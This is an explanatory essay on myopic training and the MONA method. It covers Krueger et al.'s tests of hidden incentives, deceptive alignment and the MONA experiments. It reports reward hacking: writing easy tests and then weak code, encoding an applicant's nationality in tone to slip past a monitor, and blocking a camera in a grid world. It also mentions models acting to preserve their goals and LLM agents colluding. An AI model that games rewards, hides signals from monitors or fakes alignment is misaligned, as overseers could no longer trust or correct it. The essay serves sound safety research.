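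There is a simple argument that greedy training should prevent a system from planning ahead. Suppose the objective counts only the reward within the current episode, such as one game or one conversation. A system that gives up reward now for a benefit in a later episode then gets a lower score. Each update makes low-scoring behaviour less likely, so training should eventually remove it.

*Open Problems with Myopia*, a post about ways this argument can fail, gives the example of a button that earns a system 1 point in the current episode but loses it 10 points in the next. A system that considers only the current episode always presses the button. Holding back means giving up reward now for more later, as a deceptive system would, so pressing is the safe behaviour here even though it earns less overall. The post also warns that myopic training, which concerns the update rule and the objective,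 does not necessarily produce myopic thinking in the trained system.

### How long a small cost survives

Training removes a costly behaviour only if the push against it stands out from the noise. Suppose the average push in each update is 1% as large as the random part. As with selection over many generations, the pushes grow like the number of updates, $t$, and the random parts only like $\sqrt t$, so the ratio of the two is

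$$\frac{0.01\,t}{\sqrt t} = 0.01\sqrt t$$

This ratio reaches 1 after 10,000 updates. After 1,000 updates it is only 0.3, so a short round of fine-tuning could easily leave the behaviour in place or even strengthen it. After a million updates it is 10, and the behaviour has almost no chance of surviving. Training has no fixed noise floor like a population's, so only the length of the run sets a limit. Batches 100 times as large would make the noise ten times smaller, so 100 updates would be enough, but they would use the same number of training examples.

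Rare behaviour lasts longer still. Suppose a system shows some behaviour with probability $p$, each occurrence costs $c$ in reward, and a single parameter $\theta$ controls the probability through the usual S-shaped curve, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The average update then changes the probability by about

$$\Delta p \approx -\eta\, c\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

Under the replicator equation, a type with a small fitness disadvantage $c$ loses about $c\,p(1-p)$ per generation, so a 1% disadvantage halves a rare type's share about every 70 generations, however rare it is. The rate for training has an extra factor of $p(1-p)$, which makes it much slower when $p$ is small. If $\eta c$ is 0.01, training needs about 1,200 updates to lower a behaviour's probability from 10% to 5%, and about 10,000 to lower it from 1% to 0.5%. Rarity slows training because the system seldom shows the behaviour and because a change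 in $\theta$ barely alters a probability close to zero. In a real network, behaviours share parameters, so training on common behaviours can also strengthen or weaken rare ones.

Training does not discourage a behaviour that never reduces the reward. For example, a system might be disposed to act differently in a situation that never comes up in training. No reward depends on that disposition, so training changes it only by accident.

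### A test that simple learners pass

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether supposedly myopic learners really are myopic (a 2019 version was titled *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner causes in the data it later receives. For example, a news site's recommendation program can become more accurate by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

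They designed two small environments, which they call unit tests. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always guesses zero for both has an average total squared error of 2 per round. One that always guesses zero for the first and just over 0.5 for the second adds about 0.25 to its error on the second number but removes its error on the first, for a total of about 1.25.

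The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always defects earns −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. The objective counts only the current round, so a myopic learner should defect. A learner fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

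Ordinary learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues used SGD for the prediction task and REINFORCE for the game. REINFORCE is a basic form of reinforcement learning that makes an action more or less likely according to the reward that follows it. If the learner cooperates with any fixed probability, its present move is independent of its last one, so the reward or penalty from the last move affects both options equally, and defecting always looks better by 0.5.

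### What an outer loop changes

Adding population-based training changed the results. This method trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still used the same short-sighted update rule between replacements, but large populations often failed both tests, and failures were more common when the intervals were short.

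One reason is that an outer loop can select learners on their performance over a longer period than their own updates cover, much as lineage selection did in the experiments with bacteria. But learners failed even when selection happened after every step and was based only on that step's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection then favours cooperation because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, and so tends to have a higher reward.

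In one example, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. If one starts to defect, it earns 0.5 in that round, and selection copies it over another learner. In the next round the copy earns 0.5, but the original now plays against its own defection and earns −0.5. One round later both defectors earn −0.5, less than the three learners that still cooperate. Selection then starts to replace the defectors with cooperators, so defection never takes over.

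The researchers ran two further experiments to separate the two explanations. In the first, the outer loop used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over the last $T$ steps. Cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1, so a longer horizon can produce cooperation by itself.

The second experiment had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. The learners gave no weight to future rewards, but 10 of 30 still came to cooperate most of the time. A learner that has been cooperating earns 0.5 when it first defects, which raises its estimate for defecting. If it keeps defecting, it earns −0.5 each time and the estimate falls, so the learner returns to cooperating. Learners came to cooperate only if they started with a previous move of cooperation and an artificial memory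 of a bad result from defecting. From ordinary starting points, they always learned to defect.

These failures don't involve planning. In the game, the learner is a single number that sets its probability of defecting, so it can't represent the next round. Like the bird that buries seeds, it has no foresight, but selection still gave it behaviour that brings a later benefit. A larger network might get the same result by predicting what will happen, but these tests are too simple to show whether it would.

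The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner to arrive, so selection no longer favours cooperators. With swapping, both tests gave results close to those without an outer loop, although small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not work in a larger simulation of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and they stayed or left depending on how much they liked what they saw. Population-based training made recommendations more accurate than ordinary training did, but it also changed readers' interests more and altered the mix of readers faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change only when accuracy was above 60%. Swapping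 made little difference to these changes. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the site became too different for any single way of recommending articles to suit them all.

More recently, Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, applied an outer loop to language models. The models acted as sellers in simulated two-seller markets, while another model repeatedly revised the strategic advice they shared. Tian reports that this made stable collusion possible. The outer loop rewrote instructions, whereas the one in the 2020 tests selected among learners. Earlier studies had also found that language models could reach prices above the competitive level with instructions written by people, so collusion doesn't require an outer loop.

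Engineers form a weak outer loop when they compare training runs, keep the best one and adjust the settings for the next. This may favour non-myopic systems if they judge runs by results over months of use, since that can select for effects that no single update could reward. If they judge runs only by reward within an episode, their choices add little to what the objective already selects for. Engineers choose among far fewer candidates than population-based training does, so the effect may be small.

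### Other routes to a longer horizon

A trained system could also acquire a long horizon without an outer loop, for example if its objective is based on predicted long-term results. Suppose a program writes one app feature per episode, and a manager scores the feature by guessing how many users it will attract over the next year. The program could earn high scores by learning to make the same forecast and choosing features that it expects to attract many users. It would then be planning a year ahead, even though training rewards each feature separately and immediately.

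Language models show a milder version of this. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that anticipating later text helps a model predict the next word. If a poet has chosen a rhyme in advance, for instance, a model that can guess the rhyme will better predict the words leading up to it. The usual type of language model also reuses its internal results for one word when it predicts later words, so training adjusts the processing of early words partly to improve later predictions, even though it scores each prediction separately. This extends the horizon to the end of a text, which is still far short of planning across episodes.

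Another possible route is imitation. People make long-term plans, and a model that learns to predict what people write may learn to reproduce their planning. If someone asked such a model how a particular executive would run a company, it might produce a ten-year strategy.

A long horizon could also be simpler to learn than a short one. "Collect stamps" is a shorter description of a goal than "collect stamps until midnight". If training episodes always end at midnight and nothing carries over to the next day, the two goals lead to the same behaviour and the same reward during training. The behaviour differs only when the system runs for longer.

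*Open Problems with Myopia* describes some stranger possibilities, in which a system cares only about the present episode but behaves as if it cared about later ones. Suppose the system believes that its predecessor in the last episode reasoned the same way it does. If it doesn't press the button, its predecessor probably didn't either, which spared the present system a loss of 10 points. By this reasoning, giving up 1 point leaves it 9 points better off.

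Uncertainty about time can have a similar effect. In another version, pressing the button takes 10 points from every system that exists after step 1,000. A system that can't determine which step it is in might be one of them. If it assigns this a probability above 10%, its expected loss from pressing is more than 1 point, and not pressing gives it a better expected score.

### Do updates wear such behaviour away?

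A good reply to many of these arguments is that an update depends on what a system did and how much reward followed, not on the reasoning that led to the action. A system that leaves the button alone because of an imagined agreement with its predecessor earns 1 point less than if it had pressed. Policy-gradient training, such as REINFORCE, therefore makes pressing more likely. If some parameter controlled how much weight the system gave to future episodes, training would lower it for as long as that weight reduced present reward. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* makes a similar point, and expects that systems trained this way in sufficiently similar multi-agent situations won't collude. The commenter makes an exception for training that selects among whole policies, such as population-based training.

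The reply works only where the behaviour lowers reward during training, and by enough to stand out from the noise. The stamp collector with no deadline loses no reward until someone lets it run past midnight. The forecasting program loses none either, because its long-term planning earns its high scores.

The most serious exception would be deceptive alignment, a hypothetical case in which a system has goals that differ from the training objective but scores well in order to keep those goals until after training. If the system cared only about the current episode, it would pursue its own goals at once and score lower. A long horizon would therefore improve its score, so updates could favour a long horizon, although the simple argument implies they would remove it. Researchers have since found that some language models, when told about their training, act in ways that would preserve their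 existing goals.

The simple argument therefore holds for repeated sacrifices of reward under ordinary gradient training. It does not rule out long-term goals that do not reduce reward during training, and it may predict the opposite of what happens when such goals help a system score well.

### Short-sighted on purpose

If planning far ahead can lead to harmful strategies, engineers can try to control where the foresight comes from. The Google DeepMind paper *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the optimisation short-sighted and leaving the foresight to an overseer. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

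In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose the action $a$ in situation $s$ that maximises the present reward plus the rewards it can expect later:

$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{later rewards}\right]$$

MONA replaces the second term with the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. The overseer must judge the action without observing what it leads to. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's judgements or a written scoring rule.

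In the row of types D–A–B–C, a greedy search at A moves to D because B scores only 0.99. An overseer who knew about C could add 0.11 in approval to the score for moving to B, raising it to 1.10. The greedy search would then choose B over D and continue to C, though its update rule would be as short-sighted as before. If the overseer didn't know about C, the search would still end at D.

Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward through two or more undesirable steps that work only in combination. An ordinary system can learn to take the first step because of the reward it will get after the second. MONA doesn't use later rewards to reinforce the first step, so the system has no incentive to prepare a trick for later, even one the overseer wouldn't have recognised.

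### Three test environments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how thorough they were. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, the model earned less reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

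In the second environment, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always determined the correct answer, while the applicant's finances indicated it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summary. It described the same income and expenses more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and based its decision on the tone. Its decisions changed when the researchers changed only the stated nationality. The model trained with MONA made the same decisions whichever nationality was stated, and did about as well as it could without using nationality.

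Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics, but their experiment is weak evidence that monitoring causes hidden signals. Their monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model hid it. But the model also hid it when they once reversed the penalty by mistake and gave extra reward for mentioning nationality. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training began. The experiment is still good evidence that ordinary training can produce hidden signals.

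The third environment is a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and collect the reward of 1 twice. Each move carries a penalty of 0.01, so 20 extra moves reduce the total by only 0.20. The agent learns this trick under ordinary training, but not when it looks one step ahead and receives good approval scores. MONA also removed the trick from an agent that had already learned it, as expected, because the behaviour lowers the score in every episode.

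The researchers varied the horizon of the objective in the grid. With longer horizons, the agent was more likely to block the camera. When they added noise to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

The tests have some limits. The two environments with language models had only two steps per episode. In the programming environment, the researchers also told the model to write incorrect code at first, to leave room for improvement during training. In a fourth environment, where two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, the researchers expected ordinary training to lead the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, but settled on bidding up to their limits, just as they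 did with MONA. The researchers suspect problems with the training set-up, but the result still shows that a longer horizon does not always produce the behaviour it rewards.

### What approval may depend on

MONA's protection disappears if approval depends on actual outcomes. In the loan environment, the researchers tried scoring each summary by whether a fixed copy of the model made the correct decision after reading it. The summarising model soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through its tone. It still received no future reward, but the approval score now rewarded the same trick.

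Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways for overseers to decide which actions to approve. The most cautious is to approve only actions that would help the overseers complete the task themselves. Overseers can also approve actions that look useful even if they couldn't carry out the rest of the plan, which allows more strategies. They could consult a prediction market, but traders might notice a hidden signal in a loan summary and predict a high score without mentioning that the signal was improper. The least cautious option is to wait for the real outcome and base approval on it, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

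A cautious overseer also limits what a system can learn. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of the move in advance, so MONA would have had difficulty finding it. In theory, however, if approval equals the reward that an expert could expect to earn from the next situation onwards, a perfectly trained MONA system earns at least as much as that expert, and therefore plays perfectly if the expert does.

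MONA has no matching guarantee of safety. An agent might take the first step of a trick because it happens to look useful, and then find the second step within its short horizon. It can also still take harmful actions that need only one step, such as writing code that stores the expected answers to the tests. MONA removes the incentive to influence future rewards, but a system can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action. MONA also doesn't remove long-term goals that a system already has, if those goals don't lower its reward during training. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems, since they think engineers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. They intend it for systems whose strategies people can no longer judge.

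The most practical open question is whether a trained model can replace a perfect overseer. Heath (2026) began to test this in the grid environment in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He trained one classifier to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to the trick, then used the difference between their predictions as approval.

| | Ordinary training | MONA, ideal approval | MONA, best run with learned approval |
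|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses the trick | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent does the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The first two columns use data that the original researchers released, so they confirm the published result without repeating the training. In the last column, the agent never used the trick, but it also rarely completed the task. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may not have learned enough to find the trick. Heath also ran most settings only once, and notes that longer training could make the agent more competent or bring the trick back.
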